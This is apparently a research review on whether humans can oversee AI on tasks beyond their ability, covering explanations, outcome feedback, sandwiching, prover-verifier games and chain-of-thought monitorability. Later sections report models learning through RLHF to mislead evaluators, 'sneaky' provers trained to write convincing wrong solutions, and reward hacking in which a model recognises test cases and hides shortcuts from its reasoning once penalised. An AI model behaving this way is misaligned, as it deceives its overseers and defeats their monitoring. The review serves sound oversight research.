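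The review reports results for explanations separately but doesn't divide them by expertise. Of 13 studies that compared performance with and without explanations, five found that explanations helped, six found no effect and two found harm. In three studies, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's wrong answers. The results may vary so much partly because the review counts anything meant to clarify or support the AI's decision as an explanation.

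Only a few studies in the review examined both expertise and explanations. In one, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI's confidence was low. This fits the prediction that experts gain most, and it makes sense because overseers most need to judge the evidence when the AI's answer is uncertain. But in another study, the experts who found the explanations useful performed worse.

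### Better judgement or more scepticism

Experts tend to be more sceptical of AI than non-experts. In four of the five studies in the review that measured attitudes, they trusted it less or found it less helpful. In five of ten studies, they followed its recommendations less often, while the other five found no clear pattern. Scepticism is easy to mistake for good judgement if an experiment measures only how people respond to the AI's errors, since someone who rejects every recommendation will catch every error.

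The tutors were more sceptical than the online workers but only slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When shown the answer alone, they accepted fewer wrong answers than the workers did, but also fewer right ones. The tutors accepted right answers 13 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 11 points for the workers. At these acceptance rates, the tutors' caution would have made them more accurate than the workers only if the AI had been right less than about 57% of the time.

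The radiologists rejected more of the wrong advice than the other doctors did in the earlier experiment, and agreed more often with the correct advice in the later one. Scepticism alone can't produce both results. That takes better judgement, and radiologists are better at reading X-rays. The human-resources employees were no better than students at judging résumés or at resisting wrong advice.

The pattern across these three professions suggests that expertise helps people reject bad advice only if it makes them better at the task itself. Professional experience alone may just make them less willing to accept any advice. An organisation choosing overseers would learn more from testing them unaided on a sample of cases than from their job titles. Three professions are too few to establish a rule, though, and the radiologists' results come from two separate groups of doctors.

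It is less clear whether explanations add anything to that ability. Testing this would require giving both skilled and unskilled people right and wrong advice, with and without explanations. Chen and colleagues used this design, but their tutors had no advantage to begin with. The radiologists in the experiment with arrows did have an advantage, but they received no wrong advice.

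## Whether overseers can recognise a wrong explanation when nobody tells them the right answer

Radiologists get better at reading X-rays partly because a biopsy or later scan sometimes shows them that they were wrong. Overseers can learn about an AI's explanations in the same way if they get outcome feedback, where someone tells them the right answer after each decision. They might find that the AI's explanations are usually right for rib fractures but often wrong for fluid in the lungs.

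On tasks beyond human ability, overseers often can't be told which explanations were wrong, because nobody knows the right answer. Weather forecasts are an exception, since they can soon be checked against the actual weather. But if an AI recommends a plan whose effects take 20 years to appear, feedback comes too late to help the person approving it, and an overseer could read a thousand explanations of such plans without learning which ones to trust.

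Experimenters can imitate this situation by asking participants questions with known answers and withholding those answers. Most already do, though usually for other reasons.

### Results with and without feedback

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from 74 papers. They measured synergy with a statistic called Hedges' g:

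g = (average score of people with AI − average score of the better of the two alone) / standard deviation of the scores.

Calculating g also includes a small correction for small samples. If the AI alone averages 80 points, people using it average 77, and the standard deviation is 10, then g is about −0.3. A positive g means people and AI together did better than either did alone.

The average g was −0.23, but it was 0.46 where people alone outperformed the AI and −0.54 where the AI outperformed people. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used an AI that was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest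 that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

Tasks beyond human ability resemble the hotel reviews in this respect, because the AI is better than the overseer. This is an extrapolation, because the analysis covered only tasks that people could attempt alone. One way round the problem may be not to ask people to judge the AI's whole answer. In their 2026 update on generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found more synergy where people and AI handled separate parts of a task, though they call this analysis exploratory.

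In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference to synergy, which fits the small average effect that Haag found. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspected that this average hid the effect of learning. They re-examined the same 74 studies and recorded whether participants had a chance to learn. Participants typically made about 30 decisions in one session, with no practice and no feedback. Only 10 studies gave outcome feedback in any condition.

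| Comparisons included | Number | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| With explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

When people had explanations, synergy was an estimated 0.60 higher with feedback than without it (95% interval 0 to 0.94). Feedback seemed to make no difference when they had no explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations increase synergy only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

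This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that gave it may have differed from the others in ways that also affected synergy, such as using tasks on which errors were easier to see. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the other factors from the 2024 study, one at a time, and the pattern kept the same direction, but they could not control for unrecorded differences. Only 24 comparisons, from at most 10 studies, combined explanations with feedback, and the interval for their positive estimate includes zero.

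The negative estimate for explanations without feedback is firmer, and it applies to the conditions most like overseeing AI on tasks beyond human ability. It doesn't show that the explanations did harm, because it compares people who had explanations with whichever did better alone, the human or the AI, and not with people who saw only the AI's answer.

### What people learn from feedback

More recent experiments did vary feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues gave people 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. Participants then discussed five of them with a language model, for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The experiments mainly measured whether the model could persuade participants in the fifth.

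When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, models that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for models that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48% respectively, and the researchers treat the two kinds of model as equally persuasive. Four conversations with a model that was always wrong had not made these participants more suspicious of it. People tended to trust the models from the start, so feedback mostly worked by lowering their trust in bad ones.

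Using an AI repeatedly may not teach people much by itself. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on AI recommendations without feedback, participants as a whole showed no sign of learning over time. However, Jones and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people were able to judge an adviser's quality without feedback, for instance when the adviser was much less accurate than they were. Someone who knows a subject well can roughly check advice against their own knowledge, but an overseer can't do this on a task beyond human ability.

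Even with feedback, people may learn only how often a source is right. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues replaced some of the conversations with one-line hints that named an answer without giving reasons. A good record did not increase the persuasiveness of conversations significantly more than it increased that of hints. The hints contained no arguments, so people could not have learned from them to tell the model's good arguments from its bad ones.

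Recognising a wrong explanation matters when a usually reliable model makes a mistake. In the first experiment, 24 people saw feedback that the model was right four times in a row, and then heard it argue for a false answer. It moved their confidence about as far as models with the same record did on average, whether those models argued for true or false answers. The feedback had taught these people to trust the model, but this didn't help them notice when it was wrong. However, they had only five conversations, and people might learn to recognise bad arguments after hundreds.

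### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

One of the first experiments on scalable oversight seemed to show that people could get reliable answers from an unreliable model just by talking to it. The experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), used a method called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get good answers with the model's help but without the experts', and the researchers then check their answers against the experts' answers.

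Participants answered four-option questions from specialised exams, or questions about a story they had only five minutes to read. They could ask the model anything.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

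The participants developed sensible ways of questioning the model. They asked for separate facts before asking for an answer, and restarted the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. For the stories, they asked for quotations they could find in the text. They learned to trust the model's facts more than its long chains of reasoning.

After each question, the researchers revealed the right answer, which they acknowledge would be impossible in real oversight. Participants seem to have learned little from this, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the session. The results come from just four people per task, because the researchers excluded one unusually strong performer from each group. Participants could also be very sure of a wrong answer. When the group's combined confidence on an exam question was at its maximum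 of 99%, its answer was right only 81% of the time.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for some of the success. Participants may have answered the exam questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the others. A rough calculation shows how well this could work. Suppose people knew the answers to 43% of the questions and guessed on the rest. They would score about 57%, as they did alone. If they accepted the model's answer whenever they didn't know, and it was right 57% of the time on those questions (its overall accuracy without special prompting), they would score

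0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75,

which is almost exactly what they scored with the model. The match may be a coincidence, because the model was probably less accurate on questions that people found hard. But the calculation shows that people can outperform both themselves and the model without ever spotting a bad argument.

Recchia and colleagues' own evidence comes from the length of the conversations. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and the difference was larger in a repeat of the experiment. If careful questioning had produced the gains, one might expect longer conversations to have led to right answers more often. But people probably ask more about harder questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong, so the pattern doesn't show that questioning was useless. On the stories, length and accuracy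 were unrelated, so the explanation may not apply there.

This distinction matters because deferring works only while people know some things the model doesn't. As models learn more, the overseer's own knowledge adds less, until deferring means accepting every answer.

### Two studies in which people knew little

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that participants would know little about. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that hardly anyone speaks. Each question had two possible answers.

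In the first study, 192 people each discussed four questions with a language model, which had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly beforehand. Their instructions included the questioning methods that Bowman's participants had found useful. The participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversations to 71% afterwards, but accepting the model's original answers would have given 75%.

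People showed some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Measured in log-odds, they moved about half as far towards the model's original answer when it was wrong as when it was right. Of the 192 conversations about questions the model had originally got wrong, 72 ended with the participant giving the right answer. In 20 of these, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In another 40, about one in five of the 192, people noticed the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both.

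Half of the participants also read an argument for each answer before the conversation, as in a single round of debate. They did better on the questions the model had got wrong, but their overall accuracy wasn't significantly higher.

The second study gave people far more time and let them use the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each one, they gave a first opinion, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then did about 20 minutes of online research. They knew the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". The AI also gave half of them a list of points to research.

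Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, while accepting every AI answer would have given 75%. After their research, people were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less than when it was right. A separate group of 10 people who searched the web without AI help also averaged 73%. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people with AI help.

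Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. AI answers often contain many true statements. A person who looks up several of them and finds them correct may become surer of the conclusion, even if none of them bears on the point that decides the question.

One of the Lojban questions shows how easily this could happen. Participants had to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in one word, which the AI said meant "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. The AI sensibly put the meanings of those two words at the top of its list. But it also suggested checking the words for "At the funeral, I", which were the same in both options. Confirming them would show that the AI knew some Lojban but wouldn't help participants choose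 between the translations. Experts judged that only about 40% of the AI's suggestions were likely to help a non-expert find the right answer.

Before checking a statement, overseers would therefore do well to ask whether it would be less likely to be true if the AI's answer were wrong. Judging this takes some understanding of the question the AI answered, which the overseer may lack.

### Mistakes that training makes harder to see

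Training can change which mistakes a model makes and how visible they are. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers that look right, this process can reward the model for producing such answers.

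In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this without telling any model to deceive. In one task, a model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answers, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. In the other, a model wrote short programs, and 10 students of computing or electronics had 10 minutes to judge each one. They could run the program and write their own tests.

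The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using either predicted ratings of similar arguments or predicted preferences of chatbot users. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate how people check code.

| What the model learned to satisfy | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training | Judgements that were mistaken, before and after |
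|---|---|---|
| Ratings of similar arguments | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Preferences of chatbot users | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Simple tests of programs | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

People approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were barely more correct. In the accuracy formula, b rose sharply while p hardly changed. After the first kind of training, people judged the answers less accurately than random guessing would have.

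The evaluators worked about as hard when judging the trained models' output. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. They also had warm-up examples and earned more for correct judgements. But the trained model's wrong programs often passed the few simple tests that a person had time to write. Its code was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first. The trained question-answering models argued more consistently for wrong answers and were better at finding or inventing evidence that looked relevant.

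When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models misled people far less often and got better at the tasks. This suggests that the original reward caused the problem. But rewarding correctness requires known answers, so on tasks beyond human ability, developers could do it only where something like a proof checker can supply them.

The models in this study were small and are now old, and the evaluators had little time. People with no time limit had worked out the right answers, so the tasks were hard mainly because they took effort. The study shows that ordinary training can make mistakes harder to see, but not how often it does so in current systems.

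Explanations can mislead people even without such training. In Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, participants commonly described ChatGPT's explanations as convincing, especially those with quotations, even when the quotations or reasoning were wrong. Others said they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

A careful reader can see the faults in some bad explanations. When researchers asked ChatGPT to refute a true claim that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune, it cited proposals for future missions as proof that there had been more than one. A reader can spot this error without knowing any astronomy, because a proposed mission hasn't visited anywhere. Invented statistics from an unfamiliar field are much harder to catch. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), a study of more than 200 people, found that trust in misleading explanations of wrong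 answers persisted most on harder tasks.

Without an answer key, overseers also can't easily tell whether an explanation is helping. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people judging used-car prices made the right decision 61.8% of the time with the AI's overall verdict alone, and 66.9% when they also saw its separate assessments and explanations. They improved because they followed the AI more often, and it was right 75% of the time. They were no better at telling right advice from wrong.

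If an explanation makes an overseer more likely to accept right and wrong answers by the same amount, the overseer's decisions become more accurate when the AI is right more than half the time and less accurate when it is right less than half the time. An experimenter in a laboratory knows how often the AI is right. When nobody can solve the problems, an overseer doesn't know this, so they can't tell whether approving more answers after reading explanations has improved their decisions.

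### Practising on questions with known answers

A natural response is to train overseers on questions with known answers, such as solved scientific problems, old forecasts and programs with planted bugs. They could get feedback after each decision, then apply what they had learned to new cases. Bowman and colleagues suggest something similar for future experiments, with participants practising on a different task from the one used to test them.

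The maze experiments show that people who have practised with feedback can keep using explanations well without it. The experiments had no group that practised without feedback, so we can't tell how much the feedback mattered. Berger and colleagues also looked at three studies that had recorded each decision separately, and found that people learned over time to side with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

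In the mazes, a path through a wall meant the same thing during practice and during the test. Three changes could stop such training from carrying over to problems beyond human ability.

The AI may be less reliable on harder questions. If it is right on 95% of the practice questions but 60% of the real ones, an overseer who learned to trust it during practice will trust it too much on the real questions. The people who believed a false argument after four correct ones were in a similar position, even though their feedback had been perfectly accurate.

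The signs of a mistake may also change. An overseer might learn that the AI's wrong programs usually fail on empty inputs, but a later model may handle those and fail somewhere else. Wen and colleagues found a similar problem with an automatic detector based on a model's internal activity. In earlier work, the method recognised flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that researchers had deliberately built to write them. It did little better than chance on programs from Wen and colleagues' own model, which had become misleading through ordinary training.

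Some methods of questioning work only on models that make a certain kind of mistake. Many of the successful participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study caught the model contradicting itself. The researchers point out that looking for contradictions wouldn't work on a skilled deceiver or on a model that was consistently wrong.

Training is still worth doing despite these problems, but it should be chosen carefully. Overseers could practise on wrong answers from models that had learned to be convincing, and developers could update the examples whenever the model changed. The training could also concentrate on checks that don't depend on a model's habits, such as whether a path crosses a wall or whether a quotation appears in the source.

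Overseers could practise on mathematics problems that are beyond human ability. An overseer could read an AI's written argument for a new theorem, decide whether to believe it, and then see whether the AI can turn it into a machine-checked proof. A failed attempt would not prove the argument wrong, but if a computer refuted a specific step, the overseer would learn where the argument failed. Over many theorems, the overseer might learn which written arguments deserve trust, even when no person could have found them. It is much less certain that this skill would help with a hospital plan or a claim about an AI's aims, because mistakes in those may not look like mistakes in a proof.

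## Whether people can follow the reasoning of systems better than any human

An overseer who practised on AI-written arguments for new theorems would first have to be able to follow them. But following an argument doesn't show the overseer that it reflects how the AI got its answer, or that the answer is right. Suppose a chess program recommends giving up the queen, with the explanation that this exposes the enemy king. A club player can follow that explanation, so it is legible. But it is unfaithful if the program chose the move by comparing millions of continuations and added the explanation afterwards. It also doesn't let the player verify the move, because an exposed king is only sometimes worth a queen.

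### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and it plays better than any person. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether top players could learn ideas from AlphaZero that are missing from human chess.

They began by searching for concepts inside AlphaZero's neural network, which turns each chess position into long lists of numbers. Call one such list z. A concept, in this method, is another list v of the same length, and multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the position a score, v·z. The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. They then looked for the simplest v that satisfied

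v·z (preferred line) ≥ v·z (rejected line)

at every step. Such a v represents something AlphaZero may have been trying to increase, such as the activity of its pieces. Reversing the inequality finds things it was trying to avoid. To focus on ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers used only positions where two versions of different strength disagreed about the best move.

The researchers next tested which concepts AlphaZero could teach to another AI. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final one. It trained on positions that illustrated a concept, and the researchers then tested it on new ones. It learned more from training on the concept's positions than on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

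Finally, Schut and colleagues compared the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with its activity on the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Those that survived are therefore more typical of AlphaZero's play than of human play, but some people may still have thought of them.

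The human students were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all among the world's best players. Each first chose moves in positions that illustrated three or four concepts, with four positions per concept. They then saw AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated for each position, but no verbal description of the concepts. Finally, they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

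| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero's move before | Matched AlphaZero's move after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved. The percentages fit tests of 12 positions for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean they solved five, three, two and one more positions, respectively.

In one position, the grandmaster chose the natural move, which brings a bishop directly to a certain square. AlphaZero moves the bishop further forward, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and only then retreats it to that square. The bishop ends up in the same place, but the pawn's advance has left Black's king less secure. White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. After seeing AlphaZero's calculations, the grandmaster called the move "clever" and explained why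 the pawn mattered. The grandmaster matched none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four positions for this concept, but two of four in the later test.

Other concepts were harder to teach. One involved gaining space instead of winning back lost material. A player found AlphaZero's move in an early position but rejected it in a later one, and Schut and colleagues conclude that this player probably hadn't learned the concept.

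The experiment had no control group, though the researchers could have shown other grandmasters AlphaZero's moves in random positions, as they did with the AI student. Without this comparison, we can't rule out that the later positions were easier or that players learned to expect slow, odd-looking moves. The researchers also chose positions that illustrated the concepts well, so the results show what people can learn from good teaching material, but not how much of AlphaZero's ordinary play they could follow.

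### Why learning from a system differs from checking it

The experiment counted a move as right if AlphaZero had chosen it, which is reasonable because AlphaZero is known to play better than people. The grandmasters could assume its moves were good and concentrate on working out why, whereas an overseer doesn't yet know whether an AI's answer is good.

Suppose someone had secretly altered AlphaZero so that it sometimes recommended a subtly losing move with a plausible continuation. Grandmasters who learned to imitate those moves would also have scored higher in the second test, because AlphaZero supplied both the moves they studied and the moves counted as correct. The scores therefore could not have been used to distinguish learning these errors from learning something true.

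Chess players can also test a new idea by trying it in many games and seeing whether they win, or by asking a different program. An overseer who must decide on a single large project can't run it repeatedly before deciding.

Learning from AI may still help overseers indirectly. Although nobody has tested this, a grandmaster who has absorbed some of AlphaZero's ideas might be better at judging the next program's moves, just as radiologists were better than other doctors at rejecting wrong advice about X-rays. The method may also depend on having students who could almost work out the new concepts alone. Schut and colleagues chose such strong players partly because they might be that close. A system far better than any human may have ideas that even the best humans could not understand.

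### Training an AI to write solutions that others can check

Another approach is to train a system to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems.

Researchers trained a model only to get the right answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways. Eventually they became largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and they were slower and less accurate with solutions the model wrote after training than with those it wrote before.

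To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues made the training into a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the original model and from provers in earlier rounds.
2. The prover practised two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned rewards for right solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned them for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier.

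The next verifier also trained on the new sneaky solutions, so it became harder to fool. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, models learned to satisfy a fixed standard, and their mistakes became harder to spot.

Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and contractors judged them faster and more accurately. By the end, they were about as easy to judge as the original model's solutions, although the prover now solved many more problems. The sneaky solutions seemed to become harder for people to catch, but that result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed.

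The helpful prover was still less accurate than the model trained only to give correct answers, scoring about 60% compared with 80%, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

The game has two limits that matter for superhuman systems. Like other training that rewards correctness, it needs problems with known answers. It also seems to need a verifier of suitable strength. Training worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced poor solutions. Kirchner and colleagues say that better settings might have fixed this, but they suspect that some verifiers are too weak. If so, people might be too weak to check a sufficiently advanced system, even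 if it had learned to write clearly.

### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a model could avoid the legibility tax by keeping its reasoning separate from its proof that the answer is right. Kim and Lee tested a version of this. They trained one model, the solver, only to be correct. A second model, the translator, then rewrote each solution so that a small verifier could check it, but kept the answer the same.

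The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right and the translator 56.9%, so the tax almost disappeared. In the same setting, a model trained with a version of the ordinary game got only 22.3%. Kim and Lee note that this score may be low partly because their version gave the model no chance to reason before writing its proof.

They report that the translations became shorter and better organised during training, but they did not test whether people could check them more easily. The models were also small and old. The experiment shows that a system can keep its accuracy while learning to convince a small verifier, but it does not show that people can follow the result.

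Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it gives the same answer as the solver. This is weaker than the usual meaning of faithfulness, because the translation may reach that answer through reasoning the solver didn't use. A faithful translation also repeats the solver's wrong answers, so the verifier or the person reading must still catch them.

### Measuring how much a weaker reader can use

Many models write a long chain of reasoning, often called a trace, before they answer. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) assessed how legible these traces are by testing whether a weaker model could use part of a stronger model's trace to finish the problem.

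The researchers collected about 84,000 reasoning traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school admission questions. They used only problems that all 12 models had answered correctly. They gave two small models progressively longer portions of each trace, starting with the first few per cent, and recorded whether the small models could continue to the right answer. A trace's main score is the small models' average accuracy across all these cut-off points. For example, accuracies of 20% after a quarter of the reasoning, 40% after half, 60% after three-quarters and 80% after all of it would give a score of 50%.

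A trace could score well simply because it stated the answer early. Roytburg and colleagues therefore recalculated the scores using only the part of each trace before the answer first appeared, and the ranking of the 12 models stayed similar. The ranking also stayed fairly similar when they adjusted for trace length, although longer traces generally helped more.

They conclude that more accurate models tend to write less useful traces, and report a correlation of −0.39, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, with 81% of its answers right, but its traces ranked 11th. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the next most accurate, at 70%, and its traces ranked first. Magistral-Small had middling accuracy, and its traces ranked last. Comparing the 12 models' overall ranks for accuracy and usefulness gives a correlation of only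 about −0.17, which could easily be due to chance. The results show that strong models can write reasoning that weaker models struggle to use, but they don't show that strong models generally do this.

A trace that helps a reader continue the reasoning may not help them check the answer, so Roytburg and colleagues tested checking separately. They asked weak models to judge whether traces, some with a planted mistake, were correct. On mathematics, the weak models judged more accurately when the traces came from models with higher scores. On the law-school questions, they raised fewer false alarms on traces from higher-scoring models but did not catch more mistakes. On the science questions, the researchers found no reliable benefit once they allowed for length.

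The experiment's results suggest that a weak model can check a step of arithmetic or logic from what is on the page, but often can't check a scientific claim without already knowing the relevant facts. This resembles the difference between tasks that are hard because they take effort and tasks that are hard because they require knowledge. Clear reasoning helps most with the first kind. But no people took part in the experiment, and they might struggle with different steps than a small language model does.

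### Readable reasoning and useful reasoning

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measured legibility more directly. An AI model rated traces from 0 to 4 on whether a person could read and follow the reasoning. It rated coverage separately, meaning whether the trace contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. They used difficult problems and included only correct answers.

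All five models that Emmons and colleagues tested scored at least 97% of the maximum for legibility and 95% for coverage. GPT-OSS-120B scored 99.7% and 96.7%, although its traces ranked near the bottom in Roytburg and colleagues' experiment. Both results can hold, because a ranking doesn't show how good a trace is in absolute terms, and a person may follow a text that a very small model can't use. The AI rater may also have overlooked missing steps because it could fill them in. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the rater's ability affects which steps it expects to see.

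The raters' legibility and coverage scores are meant to detect whether future training makes reasoning harder to read, not whether the reasoning is sound. One example in the rater's instructions concerns a right-angled triangle with short sides of 3 and 4. The trace correctly works out that the longest side is 5, then rejects this because of an invented "Newton's law of triangles" and calculates 2.92, but still gives 5 as the final answer. It gets full marks on both scores because a reader can follow it and it contains the correct derivation. An overseer would therefore be mistaken to treat a high score as evidence that the reasoning is valid.

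Emmons and colleagues also say that nobody can yet measure faithfulness directly, because researchers can't fully interpret what happens inside a model. They chose difficult problems because models need to write out their reasoning to solve them. On an easy problem, the written reasoning may be a justification that played no part in finding the answer.

The task's difficulty for the AI matters here, rather than its difficulty for a person. A problem that no person can solve might be easy for a very capable system. The system might then not need to write out its reasoning, and whatever it did write might reveal little about how it reached the answer. The experiments haven't shown this, but the possibility means we can't assume that readable traces will remain informative as AI improves.

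### When reasoning looks cleaner but reveals less

An overseer may read a model's reasoning both to check its answer and to find out whether it cheated. During training, models sometimes earn rewards through shortcuts, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model may write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results without solving the problem. If the model plans the shortcut in its written reasoning, the overseer may catch it. This requires the reasoning to be faithful, because an account of some other method would hide what the model did.

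Google has reported that it accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning as well. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures are from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong.

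If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then roughly, for every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. An overseer who only counted suspicious words would think the problem had shrunk by more than half, even though the model was taking more shortcuts and leaving about four times as many unmentioned.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Both were training runs, and Google describes the one with the penalty as small and not part of any production model, so the figures may not apply elsewhere. The reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts at the end, so reading it would have remained worthwhile.

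In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. Emmons and colleagues similarly advise developers not to train models on their legibility and coverage ratings, because a model might learn to score well without becoming easier to monitor.

This creates a difficulty for methods that reward clear writing. If a developer trains a model's reasoning to look convincing, the reasoning may become easier to read but less informative about what the model did. Kim and Lee's division of labour might avoid this if the developer trained only the translator to write clearly and left the solver's reasoning alone. Overseers could then check the answer using the translation and look for shortcuts in the original reasoning. Kim and Lee don't propose this, and nobody has tested it. The approach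 would fail if the solver's reasoning became unreadable, as happened when Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get the right answers.
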